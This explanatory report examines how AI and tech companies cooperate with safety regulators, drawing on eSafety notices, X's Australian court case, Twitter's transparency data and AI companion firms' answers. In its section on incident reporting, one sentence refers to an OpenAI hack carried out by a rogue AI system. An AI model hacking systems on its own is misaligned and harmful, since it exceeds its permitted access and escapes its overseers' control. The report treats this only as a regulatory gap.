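# Why AI companies differ in how far they cooperate with safety regulators

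## What regulators ask of AI companies and how cooperation is measured

On 16 October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, put the same questions about protecting children to four companies that run AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. Character.AI and Chub AI answered. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Character.AI then introduced age checks for Australian users, while Chub AI withdrew its service from the country.

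Wherever governments have begun to supervise AI companies, the companies differ in how far they cooperate. Faced with the same demand, one company answers in full, another answers in part, and a third goes to court or leaves the market. Cooperation here means how fully, promptly and truthfully a company meets a request from a public authority or a tester it appoints. The obvious traits that might predict a company's response are who owns it, what its leaders believe about regulation, and how much business and money it stands to lose. Testing whether they do requires knowing what the authorities asked for and how cooperation is measured.

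### The authorities and their requests

The main authorities are these:

- The eSafety Commissioner enforces Australia's Online Safety Act and can compel online services to report on their safety measures.
- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces a UK law of the same name.
- The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office.
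- The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models and has no power to fine anyone.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements that companies enter by choice.
- In California the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of AI incidents, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

An information notice is a regulator's formal demand for answers or documents, usually with a deadline and a penalty for not complying. Australia, Britain and the EU all punish refusal. In Australia, the four companion companies risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*. In Britain, Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on information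 gathering powers* adds that the most extreme cases could bring criminal liability. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. It can impose these fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as for failing to answer. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

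Removal requests are demands from governments and courts that a platform take down or block content. A court order binds the company in that country, but the company can usually refuse safely if an official only points to a post and cites the platform's own rules. These requests concern AI companies mainly where a chatbot and a social network share an owner, as Grok and X do.

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its public release. American and British testers rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House briefly considered making such review compulsory after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of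 software vulnerabilities on its own, but the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Illinois has since made third-party evaluation a legal requirement. In the EU, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and a developer that refuses faces the same 3% cap on fines as one that ignores an information notice.

Some laws also require companies to report safety incidents without being asked. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. New York's deadline is 72 hours. A large California developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The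 maximum European penalty for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million.

How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover the OpenAI hack, one of the first by a rogue AI system. A company could therefore have a serious incident and still have a perfect reporting record. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations the state published in November 2026 to widen incident reporting and make independent safety testing mandatory.

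Finally, companies make voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that carry no legal penalty if broken. CSIS counts twenty companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Since then, some of the commitments companies make have gained legal consequences. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, its published rules for assessing and acting on severe risks from its models. In Europe, signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties, is voluntary, but the Commission must take commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

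### Three measures and their blind spots

A compliance rate is the share of requests of one kind that a company says it met in whole or in part. Twitter's rates before and after its sale in 2022 are the main example. Outsiders can use the rate to track one company over years, but the company does the counting, and it may count removing one post out of fifty the same as removing all fifty. The rate does not measure how quickly or truthfully the company responded.

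A company's overall compliance rate also changes when the mix of requests changes. Suppose a platform obeys 90% of court orders and 30% of informal police requests. If it receives equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 60%. If court orders grow to 80% of requests, the rate rises to 78%, even though the company still obeys the same share of each kind.

An enforcement history is the record of investigations, findings and penalties against a company. Public authorities write it, so the company cannot use it to overstate its own cooperation, but it covers only formal and public dealings. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office treats technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. If a developer fixes a problem during such a dialogue,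 or stalls until the official gives up, the record does not show it.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor can receive the reports, though trade secrets may be redacted. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report publicly on incidents, but the law requires it to anonymise and aggregate the information, so outsiders will still be unable to count incidents by company.

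Outside groups publish scorecards that grade each company against a list of criteria, often the company's own promises. Scorecards cover voluntary commitments, which the other two measures miss almost entirely. But graders work mostly from public documents, so a company that publishes a lot can score well whatever its internal practices. When a document is missing, graders have to guess whether the company lacks a safeguard or prefers not to publish, and then decide how many points to give. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), gives as a reason for compulsory reporting that not all developers were voluntarily providing consistent and sufficient information.

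### Enforcement records also reflect the enforcer

Enforcement history is the easiest of the three measures to read too much into, though it looks the most objective. It depends on whom regulators choose to investigate and what companies choose to disclose, and this selection effect distorts it.

eSafety cautioned that its choice of the four AI companion companies did not in itself indicate how concerned it was about them, and that other services might comply more or less well. Staff shortages also force regulators to choose which companies to examine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030.

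AI regulation is too young to show how much such choices distort the record, but there are some numbers from older industries. Gray and Deily (1996), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, followed 41 American steel plants from 1980 to 1989, 326 plant-years in total. They had federal records of whether each plant met air pollution rules and of every enforcement action against it. Compliance and enforcement affect each other, since inspectors go where they expect violations and plants clean up because inspectors come. To separate the two effects, Gray and Deily first predicted compliance and enforcement from background facts such as a plant's equipment, its compliance costs and the local job market. They then used these predictions instead of the raw records to estimate how each affected the other. As an alternative, they used each plant's actual record from earlier years.

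The owning firm's size, diversification and cash flow had no reliable effect on compliance. But plants whose owner had no other steel plant had about 3.6 times the odds of complying (a logit coefficient, or change in log odds, of 1.29). And if all of a firm's other plants had complied the year before, the odds at a given plant were about five times higher than if none had. Gray and Deily read this second result as a corporate "attitude" towards compliance. It suggests that a company's conduct in one place helps somewhat to predict its conduct in another.

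Enforcement, by contrast, varied with the firm's size, specialisation and profitability. The coefficient on size was about −0.34 with both quantities in logarithms, so a firm with twice the workforce faced roughly a fifth fewer enforcement actions at the same expected level of compliance. Regulators also inspected plants more often if the owner's other plants had complied well over the whole decade. Gray and Deily suggest that regulators may press the firms most likely to give way without a costly legal fight, but they acknowledge that the pressure may instead have led firms to improve their other plants later. If the first explanation is right, a company with a long enforcement record can be a cooperative one.

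These enforcement results are less robust than the paper's abstract suggests. When Gray and Deily replaced predicted compliance with the plant's actual compliance in the previous year, the effect of firm size fell to almost exactly zero, and the effects of specialisation and profitability lost significance as well. The finding that firm traits matter more for enforcement than for compliance thus depends on how one measures compliance. However, plants in better compliance faced fewer enforcement actions overall in every version of the analysis Gray and Deily reported.

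Politics can also affect which firms are punished. In *Partisan bias in securities enforcement*, the legal scholar Reilly Steel studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Party control of the SEC changes with the presidency, regardless of how any one firm behaves, so Steel compared outcomes for firms as the party in charge moved closer to their own politics or further away. Steel found little sign of bias in the opening of investigations, using the change from Bush to Obama. For enforcement actions, using mainly the change from Obama to Trump, a typical increase in political alignment with the party in charge cut the likelihood of enforcement by 19.2% or 23%, depending on the specification, for a firm that otherwise had an even chance of facing it. The expected number of actions fell by 22.4% or 33.5%. Monetary sanctions fell by only about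 3%, and that estimate was not statistically significant in some specifications.

Career staff at the SEC need political appointees' approval to bring an enforcement action but not to open an investigation, which would explain the gap between the two stages. But the two estimates are based on different changes of government, so part of the gap may come from differences between the administrations.

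Research on the Environmental Protection Agency has produced similar results. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* reports no significant difference in how often the agency investigated politically connected firms, but those firms were less likely to be penalized. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, also found that firms with long-term connections through contributions and lobbying faced fewer SEC enforcement actions and lower penalties. A scandal within the agency can also affect enforcement. SEC investigations and enforcement actions both changed measurably after the press learned that some employees, under 1% of staff, had viewed pornography at work, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026).

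Investigation counts are a better measure of an AI company's cooperation than penalty counts, but neither is very reliable. A company may have no fines because it behaved well, because it has friends in government, or because its regulator is busy with other cases.

### Why compare answers to the same request

There are too few AI companies to determine statistically which traits go with cooperation by scoring each company and comparing the scores with its traits. Roughly ten qualify as frontier labs, which develop models at or near the highest current level of capability. Suppose five of them are under founder control, meaning that the founders hold enough votes to overrule other shareholders, and five are not. If four of the first five refused a request and only one of the second five did, even a split this lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five.

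The traits also tend to occur together. Elon Musk's xAI combines founder control with a leader who has quarrelled openly with regulators, so either trait would explain a refusal. Separating their effects would require companies that have one trait without the other, but three yes-or-no traits make eight combinations, and there are only ten companies. Counting each request as a separate observation does not help much, because fifty refusals by one company are still evidence about only that company. Gray and Deily studied 41 plants over a decade, and some of their results still depended on a single choice of variable.

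A better method is to compare how several companies answered the same request. The wording, deadline, maximum penalty and regulator are then the same, and the regulator's choice of targets cannot explain why two recipients behaved differently. A related method is to compare one company's behavior before and after a change of owner. Much of the product and its user base stays the same, though the political climate may change. Neither comparison can prove a cause, but both rule out the explanation that one company received a harder request.

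Answering the same question well can take much more work for one company than for another. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI and 0.4% had used Chub AI. Chub AI also had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation. It probably had little business to lose in Australia and would have had to build most of its safeguards from scratch to stay, so it may have left more because of its size than because of its attitude to regulators.

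## Twitter before and after its sale in 2022: what transparency reports show

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and later renamed it X, so its records show how one company answered the same kind of request under two owners. Twitter's own records indicate that it refused requests less often after the sale, though the change is less clear than it appears from the best-known numbers. One might have expected more refusals, because Musk, a self-described free speech absolutist, had promised less political interference with speech.

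### The first six months under Musk

Those numbers come from Russell Brandom, a journalist at the technology news site Rest of World. Brandom used Lumen, a public database of takedown requests and other government orders maintained by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Twitter sent its reports to Lumen automatically. Wynne reproduces the main findings in *Twitter is complying with more government demands under Elon Musk*. Between the sale and late April 2023, Twitter reported 971 requests from governments and courts, including some for users' private data. It complied fully with 808 (83%) and partly with 154, gave no outcome for nine, and recorded no refusals. In the year before the sale, it had complied fully with about 50% of requests.

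The lack of refusals after the sale was only a small change, since Twitter had recorded just eight in the twelve months before it, according to The Wire's *Under Musk, Twitter Is Complying With Almost All Government Takedown and Data*. Al Jazeera's *Twitter fulfilling more government censorship requests under Musk* reports that Twitter met 440 requests in full and 377 in part during those twelve months, so it was already complying at least partly with about 92% of requests. After the sale, partial compliance fell from 42% of requests to 16%, and full compliance took its place.

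### The mix of countries

Turkey sent 27% of the requests in the year before the sale and half afterwards. Germany, previously outside the top three, sent 26% after the sale. A change in which countries send requests can raise a compliance rate, as can a shift towards court orders.

A change in which countries send requests can raise a platform's overall compliance rate without any change in policy. If a platform meets 90% of requests from country A and 40% of those from country B, its overall rate is 50% when A sends a fifth of all requests (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%) and 80% when A sends four fifths. That 30-point rise is close to Twitter's 33-point rise in the Lumen data.

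The published Lumen totals do not include rates by country before the sale, so they cannot rule this explanation out. But for the change in countries to account for the whole rise, Twitter would have had to fully meet practically every request from Turkey and Germany before the sale, and only about 30% of requests from other countries. India does not fit that pattern well, since Twitter fully met 44 of India's 50 requests after the sale. The change in countries probably explains some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

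### What the Lumen sample leaves out

A more serious problem is that Lumen held only a small fraction of the requests. X's *Removal Requests* (2022), the last full report before Twitter's sale, counts 47,572 legal demands for removal in the second half of 2021. Twitter reported about 53,000 for the first half of 2022. Brandom's 971 requests over six months are about 2% of that total.

Twitter said that, where the law allowed, it sent Lumen copies of requests that had led it to withhold content. A sample chosen that way would contain few refusals, whoever owned the company. Lumen's manager, Adam Holland, believed that Twitter had historically sent a copy of everything, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Abruptly Stops Reporting On Gov’t Requests*, but the counts make that very unlikely.

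The 50% rate before the sale and the 51% in Twitter's last full report measure different things, so the similarity that Rest of World noted between them is a coincidence. The 50% covers only requests that Twitter met in full, while the 51% covers every demand after which it removed or withheld "some or all" of the content. By the broader measure, the Lumen rate before the sale was about 92%.

In six months of Lumen data, X complied fully with 83% of requests and fully or partially with 98.8%. Free Press Journal's *X Will Publicly Display Government Content Takedown Requests* (2026) repeats a claim that the rate varied between these figures "depending on the reporting period", although both match the same six months.

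The Lumen data are therefore decent evidence that Twitter began to give governments more of what they asked for in the cases it reported, but they don't reliably show how often it refused requests.

### The official counts

Twitter published its last full report before the sale in July 2022. Its update for the first half of that year gave no compliance rate, and it stopped submitting to Lumen on 15 April 2023, while Brandom was still working on the story. According to Lumen, Twitter said its data sharing policies were under review. The next full report came out in September 2024 and covered the first half of that year. No official rate exists for 2022 or 2023, which leaves a gap from ten months before the sale to fourteen months after it.

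X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* gives a rate of 71%, and its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*, which has the latest global figures, gives 82%. The 2021 rates come from Twitter's last full report and, for Japan, from Techdirt.

| Removal requests from | Acted on, July–Dec 2021 | Acted on, Jan–June 2024 | Acted on, July–Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 44% | 79% | 84% |
| Turkey | – | 68% | 86% |
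| South Korea | – | 73% | 90% |
| European Union | – | 80% | 90% |
| All others | – | 26% | 63% |
| **All requests** | **51%** | **71%** | **82%** |
| Number of requests | 47,572 | 72,703 | 97,006 |

These figures allow a much better test of the country-mix explanation, and they show that the mix accounts for less than one point of the 11-point rise during 2024. If X had acted on each group's requests at the same rate in the second half of the year as in the first, the new mix would have produced an overall rate of 71.4%. Instead, X acted on a larger share of requests from every group in the table.

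The rise from 2021 to early 2024 came largely from Japan, which sent half of all requests in 2021 and 64% in early 2024. If X had acted on 44% of Japanese requests in early 2024, as it did in 2021, its overall rate would have been about 49%, slightly below the 2021 figure. In 2021, 96% of Japan's requests cited laws on financial crime, narcotics and prostitution. If that was still true in 2024, much of the increase had little to do with political speech, the subject of most criticism of Musk's record.

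According to Quartz, which cites The Washington Post, Twitter complied with roughly 30% of requests in the years before 2021. Its compliance rate had already risen by about 20 points before Musk took over, as much as it rose between 2021 and early 2024. Some of the later increase may therefore be a continuation of that trend. X may also have changed how it counts, since its 2024 reports give the number of "cases actioned" without an explanation of whether that includes partial removals.

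### Staff, law and the cost of refusing

Musk cut Twitter's workforce by 80%, to around 1,500 people, and closed its human rights team. Coda Story's *From Turkey to India, Twitter offers censorship on demand* credits the earlier, lower compliance rate partly to policy staff who worked out which demands were legitimate, most of whom Musk dismissed. Wynne also asked whether the figures reflected Musk's stance or only a shortage of legal staff. Obeying a court order takes much less work than contesting it, which requires a lawyer who knows the country's law. On this account, the change of owner affected compliance more through budget cuts than through any view Musk held about governments.

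Musk says the company has no choice but to comply. When asked about blocking orders in India in April 2023, he told the BBC that Twitter would comply if the alternative was that "our people go to prison". In June 2023 he said that a company that disobeys local law gets shut down.

Brazil tested that claim in 2024. Musk defied a court order to block certain accounts, and the country fined X, banned it and froze the assets of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. After three weeks of defiance, X told the court that it had complied. In the same half-year, X's rate for "all others" rose from 26% to 63%. X does not list the countries in that group, so the timing may be a coincidence. But Brazil was a large market, with 21 million users, and the episode suggests that Musk would back down if the penalties for refusing were heavy enough.

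### Comparing X with other platforms

Meta, Google and TikTok all had to report on the second half of 2025 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and Maynard has built an online dashboard that combines the reports of 33 services. These reports can't be used to calculate compliance rates for comparison with Twitter's, because the law makes platforms report how many orders they received from national authorities and how fast they acted, but not how many they refused.

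X's *DSA Transparency Report*, for one April-to-September period, lists only 14 removal orders from EU countries, with median handling times between about 6 and 47 hours. X's global report counts 3,831 removal requests from the EU in the second half of 2024. The two reports must define a request differently, because the gap is too large to reflect a change in governments' behaviour.

The companies' voluntary reports do not fill the gap, so any ranking of X, Meta, Google and TikTok by compliance would be guesswork. In *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*, which covers the second half of 2025, Meta counts the pieces of content it restricted, not the requests it met or refused. It counts a post restricted in two countries twice, and it includes content that some countries oblige it to restrict automatically. Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that India's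 removal requests to Google rose 61% to 4,006 in the first half of 2026, but this figure does not show how Google responded.

Microsoft's *Government Requests for Content Removal Report* shows that the company acted on 93% of requests in the second half of 2025, compared with 82% in X's latest figures. However, South Korea sent 2,249 of the 3,170 requests, many of them about intimate images shared without consent, and Microsoft acted on 99% of South Korea's requests. Its rate for all other countries was 79%. Microsoft acted on 91% of China's requests, 3% of Taiwan's and none of Russia's 14. These differences are wide enough that the gap between Microsoft and X could come entirely from which governments asked and what they wanted removed.

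### Obeying removal requests without answering regulators

A company's removal rate is also a poor guide to how it treats other requests. During 2024, X's removal rate rose by 11 percentage points, while the share of requests for user data that it granted fell from 53% to 51%. AI companies also publish how often they grant requests for user data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, but only one of ten emergency requests. Neither figure would help predict how OpenAI answers a question about the safety of its models.

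X's record with safety regulators is worse than its removal rate suggests. Australia's eSafety Commissioner fined the company for not fully answering a notice. The notice was sent in February 2023, during the same six months in which Twitter recorded no refusals in Lumen. Ofcom later investigated X over sexualised images made with Grok.

These responses are compatible because they require different things of a company. To withhold a post in one country, it needs to make only one decision and discloses nothing about itself. To answer an information notice, it needs employees who know how its safeguards work, and it may have to admit in writing that some safeguards do not work. Cutting staff would then lead to more removals but less complete answers, because fewer people are left to contest removals or compile answers. X's figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. Either way, a high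 removal rate is no reason to expect an AI company to give safety regulators full answers.

### Whether high compliance is good

A high compliance rate can harm free expression, though the word "compliance" makes it sound good. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Al Jazeera that government takedown requests are often legally flawed, and that even lawful ones may conflict with international principles of free expression. In the second half of 2021, governments sent Twitter 326 legal demands aimed at 349 accounts of verified journalists and news outlets, including 114 demands from India, 78 from Turkey and 55 from Russia. Twitter withheld 17 posts. If it had obeyed every demand, its compliance rate would have been higher, but readers in those countries would have lost access to a lot of journalism.

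Musk's reply is that free speech means whatever a country's law allows. FIRE, an American free-speech group, has criticised this view because it would commit the company to complying with broad censorship demands abroad. The BBC's interviewer raised a related objection with Musk, that governments have an incentive to pass harsher laws if platforms obey every law. However, a foreign company has no democratic mandate to choose which national laws to follow, and many requests concern fraud or the abuse of children.

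In the United States the argument has become partisan. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee argued in a 2026 staff report that European officials had pressed platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide and so restricted what Americans can say. The European Commission rejects the censorship charge, and defenders of the DSA point out that the act leaves it to other EU and national laws to define illegal content.

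X's records partly support each side. When X withholds a post under a country's law, people elsewhere can still see it, and there were very few formal European removal orders. But Twitter first checked reported content against its own rules, and removed it from the whole platform if it broke them. If European pressure changed those rules, the change would therefore affect Americans too, and no count of removal orders would include it. The committee's case rests on that kind of informal pressure, so compliance rates can't show whether it is right.

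It is sometimes unclear whether a request comes from a government. In the autumn of 2026, X received two notices in the name of the Delhi Police, asking it to remove or withhold three accounts that document online censorship in India. According to *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (2026), neither the police nor the Indian government had confirmed by 8 November that the notices were genuine. If X waited for confirmation before acting, and counted the notices as requests, its compliance rate would fall.

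## The same questions put to many companies by Australia's regulator

Australia's information notices allow a closer comparison than removal requests do. eSafety sends them to several companies on the same day and on the same subject, then publishes a summary of each company's answers. According to its *Key Issues Brief* (2026), eSafety had sent 35 notices by mid-April 2026, including four just sent to games companies. It had taken formal action over four of the 35, sent to X, Google and Telegram.

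### How a notice works

The notices ask about the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a list of steps that the government expects online services to take to keep Australians safe. Falling short of the Expectations is not against the law, but the Online Safety Act requires a company to answer a notice about them "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". A platform can therefore admit that it does nothing to detect child abuse in livestreams without facing a penalty under this scheme, but it can be fined for leaving a question unanswered, even if its safeguards are excellent.

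eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) sets out the procedure for the notices of February 2023. Each came with a template of yes-or-no questions, requests for data and boxes for free text, all about a fixed reporting period of roughly a year. Companies had 35 days to reply and could ask for longer. eSafety then wrote back about blanks and unclear answers, and showed each company a draft of its summary before publication. It left out trade secrets and details that would help offenders. It did not check whether the answers were true, although companies have a legal duty to answer truthfully.

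eSafety gives the A$825,000 maximum penalty per contravention, not per day as some press reports do.

eSafety can also require a company to report repeatedly, or send it an information request with a 30-day deadline. No fine backs an information request, but eSafety can publish a statement that the company did not comply.

Two things limit the comparison between companies. eSafety tailored each of the February 2023 notices to the recipient's services, so the questions overlapped but weren't identical. eSafety also chooses recipients partly by how open they have been. The Act requires it to consider earlier breaches of reporting duties, and under its own guidance it may also consider how little a company has published about its safety measures. Companies that volunteer information may therefore receive fewer notices, which would make the recipients look less open than the industry as a whole.

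### Five platforms in February 2023

On 22 February 2023, eSafety asked Twitter, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord how they dealt with child sexual exploitation and abuse. It found no breach by TikTok, Twitch or Discord, but concluded that Google and Twitter had given it less information than they could have. The table draws on the full report and on eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*.

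| Company | Action over its answers | Detects abuse in livestreams | Median time to respond to user reports | Languages covered by moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | None | Yes | About 5 minutes (public content) | 73 |
| Twitch | None | Yes | 8 minutes | 24 |
| Discord | None | No | 13 hours (direct messages) | 29 |
| Google | Formal warning | Yes, on YouTube | Not given | At least 71 |
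| Twitter | A$610,500 infringement notice | Not given | Not given | 12 |

Discord's answers were frank and unflattering. It called detecting abuse in livestreams "prohibitively expensive" and said it did not block links to known abuse material or use any tools to detect grooming. These answers brought Discord bad publicity but no penalty. Microsoft had a similar experience in the first round of notices, in August 2022. It reported a median response time of two days on Skype, Teams and OneDrive, or 19 days when a case needed a second review, while Snap reported four minutes. eSafety took no formal action against either company.

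Google had better safeguards than Discord in several respects but answered less fully. It gave generic replies to specific questions and combined figures for several services when eSafety had asked about each one. Google said it could not produce some of the information in time, but it never asked for an extension. eSafety granted several extensions to companies that asked. In Google's defence, its notice covered eight services, while Twitter's covered one. Google supplied several of the missing answers after eSafety pressed it.

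Twitter left some questions blank. It did not say how quickly it responded to reports of child sexual exploitation, and it did not adequately answer questions about how many safety and public policy staff remained after the job cuts that followed Musk's purchase. Those cuts may explain why Twitter struggled with the technical questions, but it should still have been able to count its remaining staff. Twitter did disclose an embarrassing drop in the share of abuse material it detected proactively, from 90% to 75% in the three months after the sale, though it said the rate had since improved.

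Differences in resources explain little here. Google had far more money and staff than Discord or Twitch but gave eSafety less of the information it asked for.

### X's three-year court case

An infringement notice is an offer to settle. If the company pays within 28 days, the regulator cannot seek a court penalty and the company admits nothing. X did not pay, and eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* records that the company asked the Federal Court to review the case in November 2023 and that eSafety began penalty proceedings in December.

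X's main argument was that the duty to answer ended when Twitter, Inc. ceased to exist. eSafety had addressed the notice to Twitter, Inc., a Delaware company, which merged into X Corp., a Nevada company, on 15 March 2023, two weeks before the answers were due.

Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected this in the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2024). Under Australian law, a foreign company's status depends on the law of the place where it is incorporated. Under Nevada law, X Corp. took on all of Twitter's "liabilities", which Wheelahan read as including regulatory duties as well as debts. He also rejected X's arguments that eSafety had extended the deadline by sending follow-up questions, and that the infringement notice was invalid because it did not state where the breach took place. In July 2025 the Full Court dismissed X's appeal on every ground, according to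 eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*.

The merger argument raised a serious legal question, and both sides brought evidence of American law. But the argument fits poorly with the company's behaviour at the time. Twitter had confirmed in February 2023 that it was the right entity to receive the notice. Two weeks after the merger, its lawyer sent in the answers as Twitter's, reserving the company's legal rights in a covering letter and promising to "work as cooperatively as possible". If X had won, a company could have escaped an unwelcome notice by merging into another before the deadline.

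X finally admitted the breach in May 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026) lists five questions and sub-questions that X left unanswered and 25 more that it answered incompletely, although it could have done better. These fall under 14 of the notice's 31 numbered questions. The two sides agreed on a penalty of A$650,000, close to the A$687,500 maximum. Justice Wheelahan approved it and accepted three mitigating factors: the breach was short, this was Twitter's first such notice, and the answers took considerable time and resources to prepare.

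X's possible penalty depended heavily on how the days were counted. eSafety had reached A$610,500 by charging A$16,500 for each of 37 days. In court, the parties agreed that the maximum for the whole period was A$687,500. If that maximum had applied to each day separately, X could have faced a penalty of more than A$25 million.

X also agreed to pay A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. Fighting the case therefore cost it A$139,500 more than paying the original notice would have, plus its own legal fees, but delayed payment by more than two and a half years. These sums are small for a company that Musk bought for $44 billion.

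Cosoleto reports in *X Corp fined $650k for failing to respond to eSafety Commissioner notice* that X said the breaches happened during significant corporate changes caused by the merger. This is plausible for the first few weeks. X sent a fuller response on 5 May 2023, and both sides agreed that the breach ended then, so the company could find the information once it tried. But the corporate changes do not explain why X then spent two years arguing that it had not owed eSafety an answer.

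X has had other disputes with eSafety over what it must answer. In January 2024 eSafety formally notified X that its response to a 2023 notice about online hate was inaccurate and incomplete. X also challenged a notice in which eSafety asked, among other things, how Grok prevented pro-terror material. The tribunal held that eSafety may ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Expectations, and it sent the decision back to the regulator. X was more successful with this challenge than with the merger argument. Going to court can be a legitimate way to find out the limits of a regulator's powers.

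Telegram's case resembled X's. The company answered its notice 160 days late, did not pay an infringement notice of A$957,780, and went to court claiming that eSafety had addressed the wrong legal entity. It later dropped the court case. Google, which received only a warning, did not go to court.

### The same companies every six months

In July 2024 eSafety ordered eight services, including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Discord, to report on child sexual abuse every six months for two years. Repeated questions make it harder for a company to blame a gap on surprise or a short deadline. But Apple and Google gave no figures for their trust and safety staff in the first of these reports, according to eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*. eSafety's April 2026 list of enforcement actions does not include this omission, so companies left something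 out more often than the count of four actions over 35 notices suggests.

Some practices improved over the three rounds published so far. The Next Web's *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse* reports that Discord has begun blocking links to known abuse material, which it told eSafety in 2023 it did not do. Microsoft now detects live abuse in video calls, and Meta has new tools to detect grooming. The questions may have prompted these changes, but Australia also introduced enforceable codes and standards on such material in the same period. There is no good way to separate the two effects without similar companies that received no notices to compare against.

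### Four AI companion companies in October 2025

eSafety's notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI covered July to September 2025. All four companies are relatively small, and eSafety sent no notices about ChatGPT or Grok in this round, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier lab would answer. eSafety left these assistants out even though far more of the children it surveyed had used an AI assistant than an AI companion. It said that it usually limits a round to four recipients because more would delay publication, and that it had already asked X about Grok.

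The table shows what each company told eSafety. Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output to find its weaknesses.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age checks** | No robust checks; banned or suspended under-age users it found | No robust checks; took no action on under-age users | No robust checks; banned or suspended under-age users it found | No robust checks; banned or suspended under-age users it found |
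| **Safety staff** | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | None dedicated |
| **Red-teaming** | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models; changed nothing as a result |
| **Reports of child abuse material to authorities** | Known material in prompts, but not new material | Did not state that it reported any | Did not state that it reported any | Images it detected in prompts |
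| **Later changes** | Age checks for Australians; no chat for under-18s | No free access in Australia | Added instructions to refuse abuse material; promised further age checks | Blocked Australian users |

The companies with more staff generally described better safeguards, except when it came to reporting to authorities. Chub AI, which had no safety team, said it reported abuse images, while Chai, which had several people working on safety, did not say it reported anything.

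The changes in the last row came after eSafety began asking questions, but Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes may have caused some of them. The codes began to apply to AI companions on 9 March 2026. They require services to stop children from seeing sexually explicit material, either by preventing the chatbot from producing it or by checking users' ages, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Chai's statement that it offered no free access in Australia was dated 8 March, the day before the codes took effect. Chai had much more to fear from the codes than from a notice that only required it to answer questions.

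Australia tightened its rules again in November 2026, when Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. The Act sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots. The maximum penalty is 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

### Honest answers about weak safeguards

None of the four companion companies appears in eSafety's April 2026 list of enforcement actions, so they seem to have answered well enough to satisfy it, although their answers often revealed poor practices. A company can cooperate fully by admitting that it doesn't know something, even when not knowing is evidence of bad practice. Chub AI had no error rate for any of its safety tools. It also used no tools to check what its models produced, and relied instead on choosing models it believed were less likely to generate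 adult content. Nomi said it had once had error rates for some tools but no longer recorded them.

The counts of harmful material are especially easy to misread. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports about child sexual exploitation and abuse, while Nomi confirmed two. Character.AI has many more users, and it has moderators who can examine reports. A regulator that ranked companies by these counts would penalise those that looked hardest for problems.

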